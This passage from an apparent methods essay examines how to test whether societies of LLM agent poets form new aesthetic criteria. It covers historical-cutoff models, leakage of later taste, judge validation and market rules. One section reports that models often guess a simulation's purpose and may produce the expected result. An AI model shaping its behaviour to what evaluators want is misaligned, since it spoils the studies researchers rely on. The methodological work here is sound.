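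That bound is weaker than it looks. If each of 20 poets writes ten reviews a day, their world produces 73,000 in a year. At a rate of 3 in 10,000, the objection would appear about 22 times by chance, so the society would have many chances to adopt it. The solitary agents are a better comparison because they write as much as the poets do. If they also raise the objection occasionally but never come to raise it regularly, the society has selected a rare idea from the model's repertoire. That ranks above amplifying a common preference and below forming a new criterion on the scale of endogeneity set out earlier.

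Prompts also cannot cover every situation that a society creates. The Llama agents in the naming game showed no preference for M over Q until they had a history of matches and mismatches. Similarly, an agent might come to dislike explained endings only after reading several hundred reviews. Questioning can therefore show that a criterion was not common beforehand, but not that the model had no disposition to reach it.

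Barrie and Törnberg mention two techniques that do not depend on a model's answers. One is to look for a concept in the network's internal activity, and the other is to measure the probability the model assigns to a text. Either might show that the objection was unexpected. But a concept can be present in a network without affecting its judgements, and an improbable sentence may express a familiar idea.

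Another approach is to have the agents judge something no critic has written about, such as an invented art form in which artists arrange unfamiliar symbols under unfamiliar rules. Barrie and Törnberg propose something similar for games, but doubt that disguising a known game with strange characters would be enough, because a model could still recognise its structure. The invented luxury brands had the same weakness, since agents could tell from the names and prices what kind of thing they were judging.

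Agents judging a truly new art form could not rely on remembered verdicts, but they could still carry over general criteria, such as symmetry, economy and surprise, from music or architecture. Researchers could have fresh copies of the models score every work for a long list of these qualities and see whether some combination predicts the society's choices. If one does, the society has at most changed how much each quality counts. If none does, the researchers may have found a new criterion, or they may have left an old one off the list.

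### Models with a limited past

The remaining approach is to control what the model has read. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) presents a 13-billion-parameter model trained on English text from before 1931. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) presents a smaller one, TypewriterLM, whose training texts end in 1913. If a society of such agents developed a criterion that critics first put into words in the 1960s, the agents could not have learned it from those critics. Asking a current model to play a critic from 1913 is no substitute, because this does not reliably remove what the model knows about later events (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026, *Time Machine Experiments*).

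Keeping later text out of the training data is difficult because old books come with modern introductions, footnotes and library stamps. Some details of the Second World War and the division of Germany got into Talkie despite its developers' filtering. Luo and colleagues test for such leaks by measuring the probability a model assigns to descriptions of 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025. Models with a historical cutoff assign lower probabilities to later events, while a modern Llama model's probabilities stay comparatively flat. The modern model is a necessary control because later events might be harder to predict for other reasons. *Lüshi-1840* (2026), a paper on a classical Chinese model whose training text stops at 1840, attributes this point to earlier work on dated text.

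However, later events are easier to detect in a text than later tastes. A modern introduction that praises a Victorian poet for restraint may mention no event after 1900, in which case it would go unnoticed.

Taste from after the cutoff can also enter when developers teach the model to hold a conversation. Levine and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge Talkie's answers during this stage, and an earlier, smaller version came out of it "speaking in listicles". If a hundred agents built on that version had come to favour poems written as bare lists, the modern judge's influence would have been the first explanation to check. Luo and colleagues avoided some of this influence by limiting TypewriterLM's example answers to words from a historical source passage and a short list of function words, but Claude Opus still wrote the questions for their first set of examples, which people then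 reviewed. Yakura and colleagues therefore require evidence that the cutoff holds in the finished system and not only in the underlying model.

The models are also weak. TypewriterLM correctly answers 43% of a set of easy multiple-choice science questions, compared with 77% for a modern model little more than half its size. *Chronologic* (2026) reports that Talkie is only modestly good at writing in the style of a given decade, and that every model it tested keeps some of a style common to language models. If a society of such agents failed to develop a standard, it might be because its members could not follow an argument for long enough.

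Levine and colleagues also trained a "modern twin" of Talkie with the same architecture on web text. If societies of both models arrived at the same criterion, text written after 1930 would not be needed to explain it. If only the modern twin's societies did, that text would be a likely but not certain source, because the web text is also cleaner and covers different subjects. Yakura and colleagues note that no available model differs from a historical one only in its cutoff. Even a 1913 cutoff would leave in what critics had written by then. A cutoff can exclude particular sources, but a model that learns to read from people's writing will still inherit some of their taste.

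### Agents that guess the purpose

Even a model with the right past can spoil the study if it works out what the researchers hope to see. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025, revised September 2026), a review that Huxiu reported on in November 2026, found that models often can. It covers 576 simulations from 350 papers. The reviewers gave six current models the instructions from these simulations and asked what each experiment was about. The models answered correctly in 65.2% of cases. In an earlier trial with older models and 39 papers, the rate was 50.8%. The reviewers think the problem grows as models improve, although the two figures come from different sets of papers.

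The same six models classified 50.6% of the prompts as steering agents towards the result. The review's six principles call for varied agents, real interaction, memory, minimal steering, agents unaware of the purpose, and comparison with human data. 91.1% of the studies broke at least one of these principles, and only 14 studies met all six. Among the 27 studies on norms, institutions and culture, 60% of those with enough information avoided steering, and 40% hid their purpose from at least four of the six models.

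To see how much this mattered, the reviewers repeated five experiments. In one on fake news, the original prompt had told agents to show confirmation bias. Without that instruction, the share of agents that believed the news fell from 56% to 33%. In another, agents decided whether to be friends or enemies, and 61% of groups of three settled into the balanced patterns that a well-known theory predicts. That share fell to 34% when the agents had to infer relationships from conversation instead of reading them in the prompt. But one of the five results, on how social networks grow, held up after the changes.

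The review covers simulations that make claims about human society and exempts studies of machine groups for their own sake, so a society of poets doesn't need to resemble people. Two of the principles still matter, because a prompt that invites agents to "develop a distinctive aesthetic" would produce part of the result, and so would an agent's guess that the researchers want this. Researchers should prompt the poets only to write and review.

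Researchers could check whether models recognise a study by asking fresh copies what they think it is for. They should include some invented studies among the real ones, because models, like people, may claim to recognise things that don't exist. When Salganik and colleagues asked participants whether they had heard of certain bands, about 14% said they had heard of Peter on Fire, a band that was made up.

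If agents correctly guess which experiment they are in, that weakens some conclusions more than others. An agent that recognises the naming game still can't work out from that which name to choose. Flint Ashery and colleagues contrast this with the ultimatum game, where most of the models they informally questioned in 2024 said they had based their choices on existing research. Similarly, if poets in 40 worlds suspected they were in an experiment, and the worlds developed different standards, the suspicion might explain why the poets had standards at all, but not why the standards differed.

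### Judges and house rules

The variance calculation uses the poets' own scores, so it needs no outside judge, but someone still has to read the reviews and identify each world's criterion. A judge from the poets' own model family may share their inherited taste and report it as a standard they developed. Judges from several families can also make the same mistakes. In the PIMMUR review, the six models agreed only moderately with people about which prompts were steering the agents, averaging 0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The models tended to object to personality descriptions that the human experts considered legitimate.

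A better check is to test whether the judge's description predicts the members' preferences. One judge reads a world's reviews and describes its criterion in a paragraph. A second judge, from a different model family, is given only that paragraph and predicts which of two unseen stories the world's members will prefer. If it predicts better with that paragraph than with no paragraph or with another world's, the description has captured something the members use to judge stories. People should make some of the predictions too, in case the paragraph conveys more to the second judge than it would to a human reader.

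The designers' rules can matter as much as the choice of model. In *Artificial Institutions* (2026), four artificial buyers and four sellers traded under five sets of market rules, and changing only the rules altered the outcomes about as much as large differences between model families. The poets' world also has many rules, such as how many poems each agent sees, who reviews whom and whether votes are public. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026) argues that checks should match the claim a study makes, and that more of these design choices can vary in open-ended simulations. A claim about one poetry forum can be tested under that forum's rules alone, but a claim that agents can make their own standards should hold under several sets of rules and without private instructions from the agents' owners, which some owners gave on Moltbook.
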